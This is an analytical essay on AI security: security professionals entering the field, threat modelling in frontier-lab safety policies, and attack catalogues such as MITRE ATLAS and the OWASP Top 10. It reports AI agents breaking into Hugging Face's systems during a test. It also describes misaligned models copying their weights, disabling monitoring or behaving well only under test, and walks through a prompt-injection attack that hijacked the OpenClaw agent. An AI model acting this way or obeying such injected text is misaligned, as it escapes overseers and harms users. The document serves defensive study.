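The founder of an Australian AI security company has described starting the firm. The founder had worked as a data scientist and then in cybersecurity, and in 2023 was acting technical director of an AI group at Australia's signals agency while finishing a doctorate on attacks against machine learning. Colleagues in intelligence already took AI security seriously, but many people outside had never heard the term. The founder left to change that, but found no grant funding and few customers who wanted to discuss long-term dangers. Customers would pay for help with privacy, regulation and reputation, so the company offered that. This is one person's recollection,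 but it suggests that customers can strongly influence what a specialist firm works on.

### Deliberate recruiting

In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours makes an unusually direct case to security professionals, saying they can apply for jobs immediately, without retraining, and use familiar methods against thieves and spies who have vast resources. Frontier companies pay a lot, and even non-profits can match the pay of other security employers, though government jobs pay less. For someone well suited to it, 80,000 Hours says, the work "may be the best way for you to have a social impact".

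80,000 Hours also argues that a security expert can learn enough about AI more easily than an AI expert can learn security. Most roles require little or no knowledge of AI at the start, and people can teach themselves the basics or learn them on the job. Learning to think like an attacker takes years, and 80,000 Hours considers the problems too urgent to wait for AI specialists to learn this. Experienced security staff can also tell researchers when they are reinventing something.

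This seems right for guarding a data centre or vetting staff, where the work is much the same as elsewhere. It is less convincing for finding a hidden backdoor in a model, which requires knowing how training works. 80,000 Hours partly concedes this, since it describes people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of machine learning as rare and in acute demand.

The guide also describes the accident framing in security terms. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal could behave like a human attacker, but with wider access to a company's systems than any single employee. It might copy its weights elsewhere or disable the software that monitors it. Security engineers can recognise this kind of badly behaved insider more easily than the powerful optimiser that Yudkowsky had asked security-minded readers to imagine in his dialogues. Several companies and non-profits now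 pay people to work on the problem.

People who want to explore before applying can attend a week-long bootcamp or the AI Security Forum, a conference. The Australian founder recalls that a 2023 meeting of the Forum was the first time they had seen more than a handful of AI security professionals in one room. Anthropic and Heron, which also gives career advice, run research fellowships for professionals. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offers funding for career changes. 80,000 Hours does not say how many people have changed careers through these programmes.

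### What the security community believes about AI

The best numbers on attitudes come from people who already work on AI policy. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely, supported the project. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

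| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which threats from AI belong in the top three? | Misuse by adversaries, 72%; automated disinformation, 51%; security weaknesses in AI systems, 39%; people gradually ceding decisions to AI, 39% |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
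| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |

Misuse was respondents' top concern, as the security framing would suggest, but nearly nine in ten also put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more. They gave much lower odds of mass death, so many probably had in mind something short of disaster, such as an AI agent that ignores its limits. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their models had broken into real systems during tests.

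These figures describe people who have already moved towards AI much better than they describe the professions those people came from. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. More than 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and only 16% named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in AI risk are probably overrepresented. All respondents were based in the United States. The survey listed the answers in the same order for everyone, which may have favoured answers near the top.

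A July 2025 roundtable in Washington gives a less precise picture but discussed everyday cybercrime more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises the views of about fifty experts from government, universities and industry. They broadly agreed that AI had so far changed attackers' work only incrementally. Phishing and stolen passwords still made plenty of money, so criminals had little reason to build new tools. The participants worried more about AI companies' weak security and the theft of model weights.

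FLI also funded this event, and its staff wrote the background paper on model weights. The summary gives no vote counts, so it is hard to know how many participants held each view or how much the agenda shaped the discussion. Two months later, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work. That makes "incremental" seem too mild for the most capable attackers, although even they relied mostly on existing tools.

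Another background paper, by Oliver Stephenson of the Federation, described a recurring disagreement in which AI researchers expect a revolution and specialists in other fields expect obstacles. Both groups have been badly wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are still employed. In 1997 an astrophysicist thought computers might need a hundred years to beat the best players of the board game Go, but they needed about twenty. Stephenson wanted the AI and cybersecurity communities to agree on basic facts. They still needed to do so seven years after the Malicious Use report called for cooperation, which suggests that the call had only limited success.

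Survey respondents and roundtable participants both complained that government lacks people who can judge AI for themselves. The respondents said this left officials dependent on companies' claims, and the participants called the missing skill "translation capacity".

### What keeps practitioners away

Many security professionals are tired of AI marketing. The Australian founder says vendors spent more than a decade selling them supposedly revolutionary AI products, many of which did little. By the time capable models arrived, people had learned to ignore such claims. Some survey respondents were similarly impatient. One complained that AI companies "keep saying 'everything is possible'" while their models fail badly in national security work. This scepticism is sensible, but it makes a real change harder to notice.

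Employers are another obstacle because they usually decide what training a security team receives, and they are more likely to pay for a course that helps them satisfy a regulator than for one about losing control of AI. The founder's company advertises its course mainly through compliance and career prospects, even though it also covers AI safety. Grants for changing careers can bypass employers, but they mostly help people who are already prepared to leave.

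The founder also says that interested practitioners struggle to find suitable openings. The jobs they find usually involve protecting an ordinary company's AI tools or checking that the company follows the rules. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, says the field is short of people almost everywhere. Both may be right, because the field is small and closely connected, and people hear about jobs and good candidates by word of mouth. Much of the work is in the United States or Britain, and a security clearance can help. Newcomers may also have little supervision and few colleagues with security experience, and 80,000 Hours warns that what they build may not be used much.

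### Whether the framing caused the moves

The security framing came before most of these moves and could have caused them, but the delay makes that less likely. Brundage and colleagues invited security experts into the discussion in 2018. According to the Australian founder, most cybersecurity people they knew in 2020 still doubted that AI would change their field much. The founder thinks AI security became a sought-after skill only in the year or so before mid-2026, with the arrival of AI agents and Mythos. If the founder's account is typical, better models did more to attract practitioners than the security framing did.

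But AI models' hacking ability cannot explain the earlier moves. When Nakasone joined OpenAI, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. Matheny took over RAND four months before ChatGPT came out, and his interest in catastrophic risk had begun with biology.

Commercial demand explains more of the company appointments. After ChatGPT, OpenAI had a famous product and a lot of customer data to protect, and it mentioned that data when it appointed Nakasone. Anthropic's council and Meyer's job fit its efforts to win government customers. The companies might have hired former officials for these reasons even if nobody had described AI risk in terms of rival states.

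Pay probably helped AI companies recruit engineers. It is a weaker explanation for moves to government, where salaries are lower, and it gives a well-paid engineer no particular reason to choose work on catastrophic risks over ordinary security. Competitive pay at non-profits may matter mainly because people no longer have to take a large pay cut to work there.

Government orders have also created work. Governments began setting up AI institutes in 2023, and these needed people who could test models for dangerous abilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt frontier models faster, though this came too late to explain the appointments of 2024 and 2025. Rules on privacy and risk management also created a market for training. The founder says that students who signed up for practical reasons often finished the course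 alarmed about AI safety. The founder sells the course and so has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible that some people became concerned only after they took the job.

The framing probably had more influence on what people worked on after they arrived. OpenAI wanted Nakasone's help in protecting its weights, and 80,000 Hours presents a misaligned model as an intruder to contain. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, presented AI as a tool for protecting ordinary software, and its contestants seem mostly to have gone on building such tools. They had chosen to enter a software contest, so this is not a fair test, but it suggests that people interested in AI don't work on its dangers unless somebody describes those dangers as a security problem and pays them to work on it.

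## Threat modelling in frontier AI safety policies

Security engineers usually write a threat model before they choose defences. It describes who might attack what, by which route and with what result. AI companies now use the same method to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

An engineer modelling threats to a small accountancy firm would start with its assets, such as clients' tax records and the ability to file returns on time. The most likely adversary is a ransomware gang. The engineer works out how the gang might get in, perhaps through an infected email or a neglected remote-login page, and chooses mitigations, such as a second login step and offline backups. Some risk always remains. If the firm depends on an old program that nobody can update, the owner has to decide whether to replace it or accept the risk.

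### The attack chain

To find the routes, engineers often divide an intrusion into stages. The best-known version, the Cyber Kill Chain from the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin, has seven. An attack on the accountancy firm might go like this:

1. Reconnaissance: the gang learns the names of the staff and which software they use.
2. Weaponisation: it hides malicious code in a document.
3. Delivery: it emails the document to a bookkeeper as an unpaid invoice.
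4. Exploitation: the bookkeeper opens the invoice, and the code uses a flaw in her software to start running.
5. Installation: the code adds a program that restarts whenever the computer does.
6. Command and control: the program contacts the gang's server for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the gang copies the tax records, encrypts the originals and demands money.

The firm can stop this attack by disrupting any one stage. A filter might catch the email, for example, or a firewall might block the connection to the gang's server. Real attackers skip and repeat stages, but the chain still helps a defender decide where to spend a limited budget.

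### From attack chain to capability threshold

The Frontier Model Forum advises AI companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack chain and the likely damage. The companies can then look for bottlenecks, the difficult stages where help from a model could matter most.

Suppose the gang already writes convincing emails but has to buy its exploits because none of its members can find new flaws in accounting software. A model that improved the emails would help a little, whereas one that found flaws would remove the bottleneck. The developer would therefore set a capability threshold at the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, test each new model for that ability, and decide in advance what protections a model that has it must have.

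Google DeepMind describes setting its thresholds in a similar way. It identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

### Three companies' policies on cyber misuse

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework has one such level for cyber misuse. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't specify an attacker, although the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies people with low to medium resources.

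Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached the cyber level. The safeguards can include monitoring, identity checks and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The company recommends only moderate security for the model's weights, even though it thinks states might want them. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, so stronger security would probably not be worth the harm to innovation. This assumes that defenders will keep up, which is still uncertain.

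OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra reached, it also requires safeguards during development. High covers models that could help with complex intrusions or with exploits for unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By December 2025, after a steep rise in its models' scores on hacking puzzles, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

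Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ most over what happens before release. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it thinks background checks and access limits are enough to stop misuse by its own staff. OpenAI's Critical level applies inside the company too.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its first policy, in 2023, tied levels of capability to required protections and promised a pause if the company could not put them in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. The July 2026 policy combines industry-wide recommendations with a safety roadmap and risk reports, and includes a procedure for external review. Anthropic still delayed the release of Mythos Preview, so a company's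 actions cannot be fully predicted from its policy.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI leave much of the judgement to their own staff. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's framework for its limited external accountability. Google DeepMind may also accept a release more readily if similar models with weak safeguards are already public. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, which may add little danger, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the others.

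### Risk scenarios in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* limits companies' freedom to choose which dangers to consider. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but CSET notes that signatories face less paperwork than companies that prove compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. CSET also judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

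Signatories to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* must consider at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also write scenarios showing how these risks could arise in real conditions, according to the encyclopedia article on the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four kinds of risk.

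The requirement extends threat modelling to loss of control, which is part of the accident framing. But companies still write their own scenarios, and a company that considers only unskilled attackers could conclude that modest safeguards are enough.

### Which stages cost attackers most

A Google DeepMind team tried to base its scenarios on evidence. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger is that AI will let attackers carry out resource-intensive stages of an attack with few resources. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the Malicious Use report.

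They compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods, and the team wanted to track the cost of a basket of attacks. To choose the basket, they examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They settled on seven common types, including phishing, malware and attacks through unknown flaws.

To find the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. On average, weaponisation accounted for 36% of the cost, reconnaissance 19% and installation 3%. On these figures, halving the cost of weaponisation would make the average attack about 18% cheaper, compared with less than 2% for installation.

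With only 13 cases, one unusual attack can change the averages. The "actions on objectives" stage averaged 17.6% of the cost, but 11% without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The assumption about skill matters more, because an expert may quickly finish a stage that a beginner could not complete at all. The survey is therefore weak evidence of where a model would help beginners most.

Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), and it solved 11. The model did much better at avoiding detection (40%) than at exploiting vulnerabilities (6%), and the team concluded that existing tests covered evasion too little. Irregular later found the opposite pattern in GPT-6 Astra, though with different tests. A company that had set its threshold based on the 2025 Gemini results might have been monitoring the wrong skill. The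 team expected to keep updating its framework.

### A worked example

Cheaper attacks can cause more harm in several ways. The figures in this table are invented. Each group makes four attempts a year, and each successful attack costs its victim $2 million.

| Case | Groups | Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 5% | 10 | $20m |
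| AI improves the attacks | 50 | 8% | 16 | $32m |
| AI attracts more attackers | 80 | 5% | 16 | $32m |
| Both | 80 | 8% | 25.6 | $51.2m |

Improving one link of the chain can be enough to raise the overall success rate from about 5% to 8%. This happens, for example, if five steps each work 55% of the time and a model raises one of them to 88%.

AI adds $12 million of harm in both middle cases, but the two cases call for different responses and different evidence. If existing gangs are succeeding more often, their targets need better defences. If new gangs are entering the business, an AI developer might do more good by checking who opens an account. Tests on a cyber range can help measure success rates, but not how many people will take up crime because a model has made it easier.

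When both changes happen, the total is $51.2 million. Adding the two separate increases to the original $20 million gives only $44 million, which leaves out the $7.2 million that arises because the new groups also benefit from the higher success rate. The $51.2 million figure may be too high, since newcomers are often less skilled. If the 30 new groups succeeded only 3% of the time while the original 50 reached 8%, the total would be $39.2 million. An analyst who estimated only the overall increase in risk from AI would miss these differences.

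### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of calculation to nine types of attack. Most of the lead researchers worked at SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray and colleagues argue that a company can't use a capability threshold to work out how much its protections reduce risk, because nobody has measured the risk itself.

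Their scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, first without useful AI and then with it. They broke down the chance of success by attack step, using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

Forty-three cybersecurity experts were asked to help model ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed. Each estimated how the values used to calculate losses would change as AI models solved harder problems on two hacking benchmarks, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew values from the ranges to produce a distribution of annual losses.

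This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios. Instead, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and amateur phishing showed the largest proportional increase. Estimated losses fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for top-level espionage. The simulated experts thought AI could mislead or slow skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which by itself lowered the average, so the fall may be partly an artefact of the method.

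No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. In the one scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated, Claude's estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the experts' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times Claude's.

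The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently without noticing it. This disagreement is a reason to estimate the number of attackers separately, but also shows that nobody knows this number well.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that criminals have full access to an AI model's abilities and that defenders do not improve. Their risk models therefore cannot yet estimate how much safeguards reduce risk, a limitation they had also criticised in thresholds. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

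### Where the method fits AI poorly

Threat modellers rely heavily on past attacks, but some of the worst harms have no precedent. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If the number of such attackers is currently zero, doubling it still gives zero, so modellers have to guess an absolute number. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a wholly new kind of attack would require a different approach. Even for ordinary crime, the data is incomplete because victims often hide attacks and criminals seldom publicise their failures.

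Murray and colleagues reply that other dangerous industries, including nuclear power, also rely on expert judgement where they lack data. Publishing the estimates lets critics see where they disagree. This is a good reason to make the estimates, but they are less trustworthy than an engineer's failure rate for a pump because criminals change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for instance, used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them.

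A general-purpose model also lacks the clear boundaries of the accountancy firm's network, because nobody can list everything that customers might do with the model or every tool they might connect to it. Developers therefore start from a few severe harms and work backwards. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that outsiders are likely to add, and reassesses them when their abilities change materially. The EU code requires companies to look for serious risks beyond the four it specifies.

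These measures make the problem manageable, but they can't guarantee that the list of harms is complete. Murray and colleagues favoured types of attack that were already common, which improves their estimates but could leave out new dangers. They also warn that nine narrow scenarios do not show how much AI changes cyber risk worldwide.

Threat modelling is hardest to apply when the model itself is the source of harm. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal had asked them to, and checks on customers would not have stopped them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the incident had made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training more urgent.

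One response is to treat the model as a possible insider threat, as the SL5 draft does. Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for models that might understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Once a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the danger of using the model inside and outside Google. It also uses RAND's security levels as a guide to stopping a model from copying itself out, while acknowledging that RAND did not design them for this.

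The comparison with a disloyal employee is useful but incomplete. A company can run a model through thousands of tests and record everything it does, which no employee would accept. But it can't check a model's past conduct in other jobs or assume it wants money. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends.

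## MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and other catalogues of attacks on AI systems

Security teams usually start a threat model from a public catalogue of attacks that others have seen or tried. Since 2020, several organisations have published such catalogues for AI systems, in formats that security staff already knew from ordinary networks and websites.

### Why security teams share catalogues

A shared name for an attack can change how people respond to it. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from EC-Council, which sells security certifications, gives the example of poisoned training data. An engineer who finds odd records in a training set may see a quality problem and delete them, but if she knows that attackers plant such records, she may call the security team.

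A team can also mark the attacks in a catalogue that its defences would catch and see which remain. Instructors plan courses around the entries, and buyers can ask a supplier how its product deals with each one.

The AI catalogues follow two older models. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, began ATT&CK in 2013 to describe how intruders behave inside company networks. ATT&CK is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning a goal of the attacker such as stealing passwords, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. The October 2026 release has 227 techniques for company systems and covers 182 hacking groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

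The OWASP Top 10 is much shorter, and much of its appeal is that a busy developer can learn ten entries. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers have listed the most serious risks to web applications since 2003.

### From the 2020 matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS. The partners included IBM, Nvidia, Airbus and the University of Toronto, according to Two Six Labs, another partner.

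Microsoft, MITRE and their partners made the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became ATLAS, for people who already worked in security. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that 25 of the 28 businesses surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts generally thought of attacks on these systems as a problem for the future. Microsoft argued that protecting them was a job for information security, and the partners copied the layout of ATT&CK so that analysts wouldn't have to learn a new one. Analysts also knew part of the material already, because attackers mixed familiar methods such as phishing with attacks on the model itself.

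Microsoft and MITRE asked security analysts to treat AI as part of their existing job, whereas the Malicious Use report by Brundage and colleagues, two years earlier, had mainly asked AI researchers to learn from computer security.

MITRE opened the website for ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, in June 2021. In November 2023 it announced that it had worked with Microsoft to add attacks on generative AI (MITRE, 2023). The table combines release notes from MITRE (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) with later counts from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and from EC-Council. EC-Council's total for techniques appears to include sub-techniques.

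| Date | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026 | 16 | 178 | 37 | 68 |

ATLAS gained about as many techniques in the year after September 2025 as in the four years before it. Many of the new ones concern AI agents, which use tools and take actions with little supervision. More people were also looking for attacks, so the attacks themselves may not have increased at the same rate. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for their help, including five banks and a hospital company. Cunningham, who manages research at the MITRE centre behind this work, used to be an operator in the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations.

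### What an ATLAS entry contains

Fourteen of the 16 tactics in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from typing questions into a public service to learning everything about its internals. "AI attack staging" covers preparation, such as training a similar model to practise on.

In ATLAS, MITRE links techniques to mitigations and gives each technique one of three maturity labels. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. It has set a lower bar for ATLAS than for ATT&CK, which relies on observed intrusions. That is sensible in a young field, but a reader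 who ignores the labels could mistake a laboratory result for a common attack.

Some of the entries describe costly crimes. MITRE (2023) cites a fraud that exploited a tax authority's face-recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* reports that the attackers used a virtual camera app to present generated video of their victims to the system. They then logged in to the tax system as the victims and sent invoices to supposed clients.

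### Four attacks on OpenClaw

In early 2026 MITRE investigated four attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read messages, search the web and run commands on its owner's computer. MITRE's report (2026) is dated 9 February, six days after the last demonstration.

In that attack, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The instructions imitated the agent's own control signals, so when the agent read the page, it ran a program without asking its owner. The program added lasting instructions to text the agent would read in future, which let the researchers send the agent new orders from a remote server. The table maps the attack in simplified form, with one relevant mitigation from ATLAS for each step.

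| What happened | Tactic | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened a web page with hidden instructions | Initial access | Filter what goes into and comes out of the model |
| It followed them and ran a program | Execution | Restrict the agent's tools once it has read untrusted text |
| The program changed the agent's standing instructions | Persistence | Control and record changes to the agent's memory |
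| The researchers sent further orders | Command and control | Log the agent's actions and watch for unusual ones |

Anyone who has worked with ATT&CK would recognise the four tactics, even if they had never studied a language model. MITRE identified seven new techniques in the investigation. For three of the techniques in its summary, including escaping from a restricted environment onto the owner's computer, it listed the mitigation as still under investigation.

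### Why prompt injection has no simple patch

HiddenLayer used prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend. The attacker can type the instructions directly or, as HiddenLayer did, leave them where the model will read them. For example, an office assistant that summarises email might open a message containing hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

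Another of the OpenClaw attacks used a more ordinary flaw that could give the attacker control of the computer after a single click on a malicious link. That flaw is listed by number in the public register of vulnerabilities and affects particular versions of the software. The developers can correct the code, and owners can install the new version. Prompt injection doesn't come from a faulty line of code, so it can't be fixed this way.

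Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something else, such as a surname. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and any part of that sequence can influence what it does next. In December 2025 Britain's NCSC warned that developers might therefore never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

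Developers can train models to ignore suspicious instructions and use filters to catch them, but attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through. The team tailored its attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

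Much of the practical advice is therefore about limiting the damage. MITRE suggests blocking an agent from using its tools automatically once it has read untrusted text, and asking the user to confirm any action with serious consequences. This makes the agent less useful, since people buy an assistant partly to avoid approving every email. MITRE acknowledges this tradeoff and recommends closer supervision for more consequential tasks. The Malicious Use report asked in 2018 what would replace a patch for an AI system. For prompt injection, the best answer so far is to assume that some attacks will work and give the model less power to do harm.

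### OWASP's lists for language models and agents

OWASP put prompt injection at the top of both the 2023 and 2025 editions of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Steve Wilson, a software executive, started the project in 2023. Nearly 500 people joined, and about 125 of them contributed actively. They wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting.

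A separate list for AI agents followed in December 2025. The names below are OWASP's, slightly shortened.

| Rank | Language models, 2023 | Language models, 2025 | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Identity and privilege abuse |
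| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Supply chain | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Cascading failures |
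| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Exploitation of human trust |
| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Rogue agents |

The 2025 edition reflects how companies had started to use the models. System prompt leakage means revealing the developer's hidden instructions, which sometimes contain passwords. The entry on vectors and embeddings covers the databases that many chatbots use to retrieve a company's documents.

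In November 2024, OWASP dropped model theft as a separate entry in its Top 10. It moved the copying of a model through repeated queries into "unbounded consumption", an entry mostly about runaway use of computing power. Six months earlier, RAND had published its report on protecting model weights from foreign states. The two organisations weren't necessarily disagreeing, because most companies that build a chatbot rent the model from somebody else and have no weights to protect.

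The list for agents focuses on what can go wrong when a model can act. Its entries include goal hijacking, which often results from prompt injection, and cascading failures, in which an error spreads from one agent to others. The last entry, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended function and may behave deceptively.

### Ranking by vote

A vote is a questionable way to rank risks. Voters may choose attacks they have recently read about, or ones their employer's product detects. OWASP's ranking for language models does not include figures for how often each attack succeeds or how much it costs victims, so a company can't tell whether the second entry is slightly worse than the sixth or ten times worse.

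OWASP answered part of this criticism in the 2021 edition of its original web list, which took eight entries from data on flaws that testers had found and two from a survey of practitioners. It argued that such data describe past flaws and mostly capture what automated tools can test for, whereas experienced people notice new problems before anyone has written a test. This was a good argument for the first language-model list in 2023, when few incidents had been recorded, but it weakens as more accumulate. MITRE avoids the difficulty in ATLAS by labelling techniques according to the evidence for them and leaving users to set priorities for their own systems.

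People may also treat a short list as complete. OWASP's maintainers call the web Top 10 primarily an awareness document, but acknowledge that many organisations use it as a standard. On the other hand, the consultancy Thoughtworks found in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary, which a catalogue can provide, often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. A catalogue is probably more useful when someone on the team understands the system well enough to ask what the list has missed.

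### NIST's taxonomy and official guidance

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in final form in January 2024 and revised in 2025, is closer to the research literature. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control, and by the stage of the model's life when the attack happens. Vectra AI lists the taxonomy's four main categories as evasion (altered inputs), poisoning (corrupted training data), privacy and abuse. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. In an abuse attack, someone plants false information in a source that the system relies on, such as a web page.

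The NIST taxonomy helps explain why an attack works and what is wrong with the known defences. ATLAS is more convenient during an incident, because an analyst can use it to look up the next likely step. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote the NIST taxonomy and, before it, the Malicious Use report.

Government agencies have concentrated on telling organisations what to do. In November 2023 the NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, and their advice includes modelling threats, checking suppliers, protecting the model and preparing for incidents. Most of it would suit any important software, but the guidelines also cover dangers specific to AI, such as prompt injection and poisoned data. In January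 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice that built on the guidelines.

### Who uses the catalogues

Much of the evidence that people use ATLAS comes from those who help make it or sell training in it. Microsoft, one of its main contributors, called it the "de facto Rosetta Stone" for security professionals in MITRE's 2023 fact sheet. EC-Council sells a certification in attacking AI systems that covers more than 15 ATLAS techniques. In March 2023, MITRE also began working with NATO on threats to AI.

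Thoughtworks, which is more detached, rated ATLAS "Assess" in April 2026, a category for tools it considers worth exploring, without recommending them for general use. None of this shows how many organisations consult ATLAS regularly, or whether those that do suffer fewer successful attacks. The banks' contributions are somewhat better evidence, since a bank has little reason to spend staff time on a catalogue its own security team doesn't need.

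### Catastrophic misuse and misaligned models

The catalogues are an easy way into AI for security staff, because an analyst can protect a customer service chatbot from prompt injection without believing that AGI is near or that AI could kill millions of people. But the work they lead to is mainly defending a company's own AI systems against outsiders. MITRE defines "impact", the last tactic in the ATLAS matrix, as an attempt to manipulate, interrupt, undermine confidence in or destroy the victim's AI systems and data.

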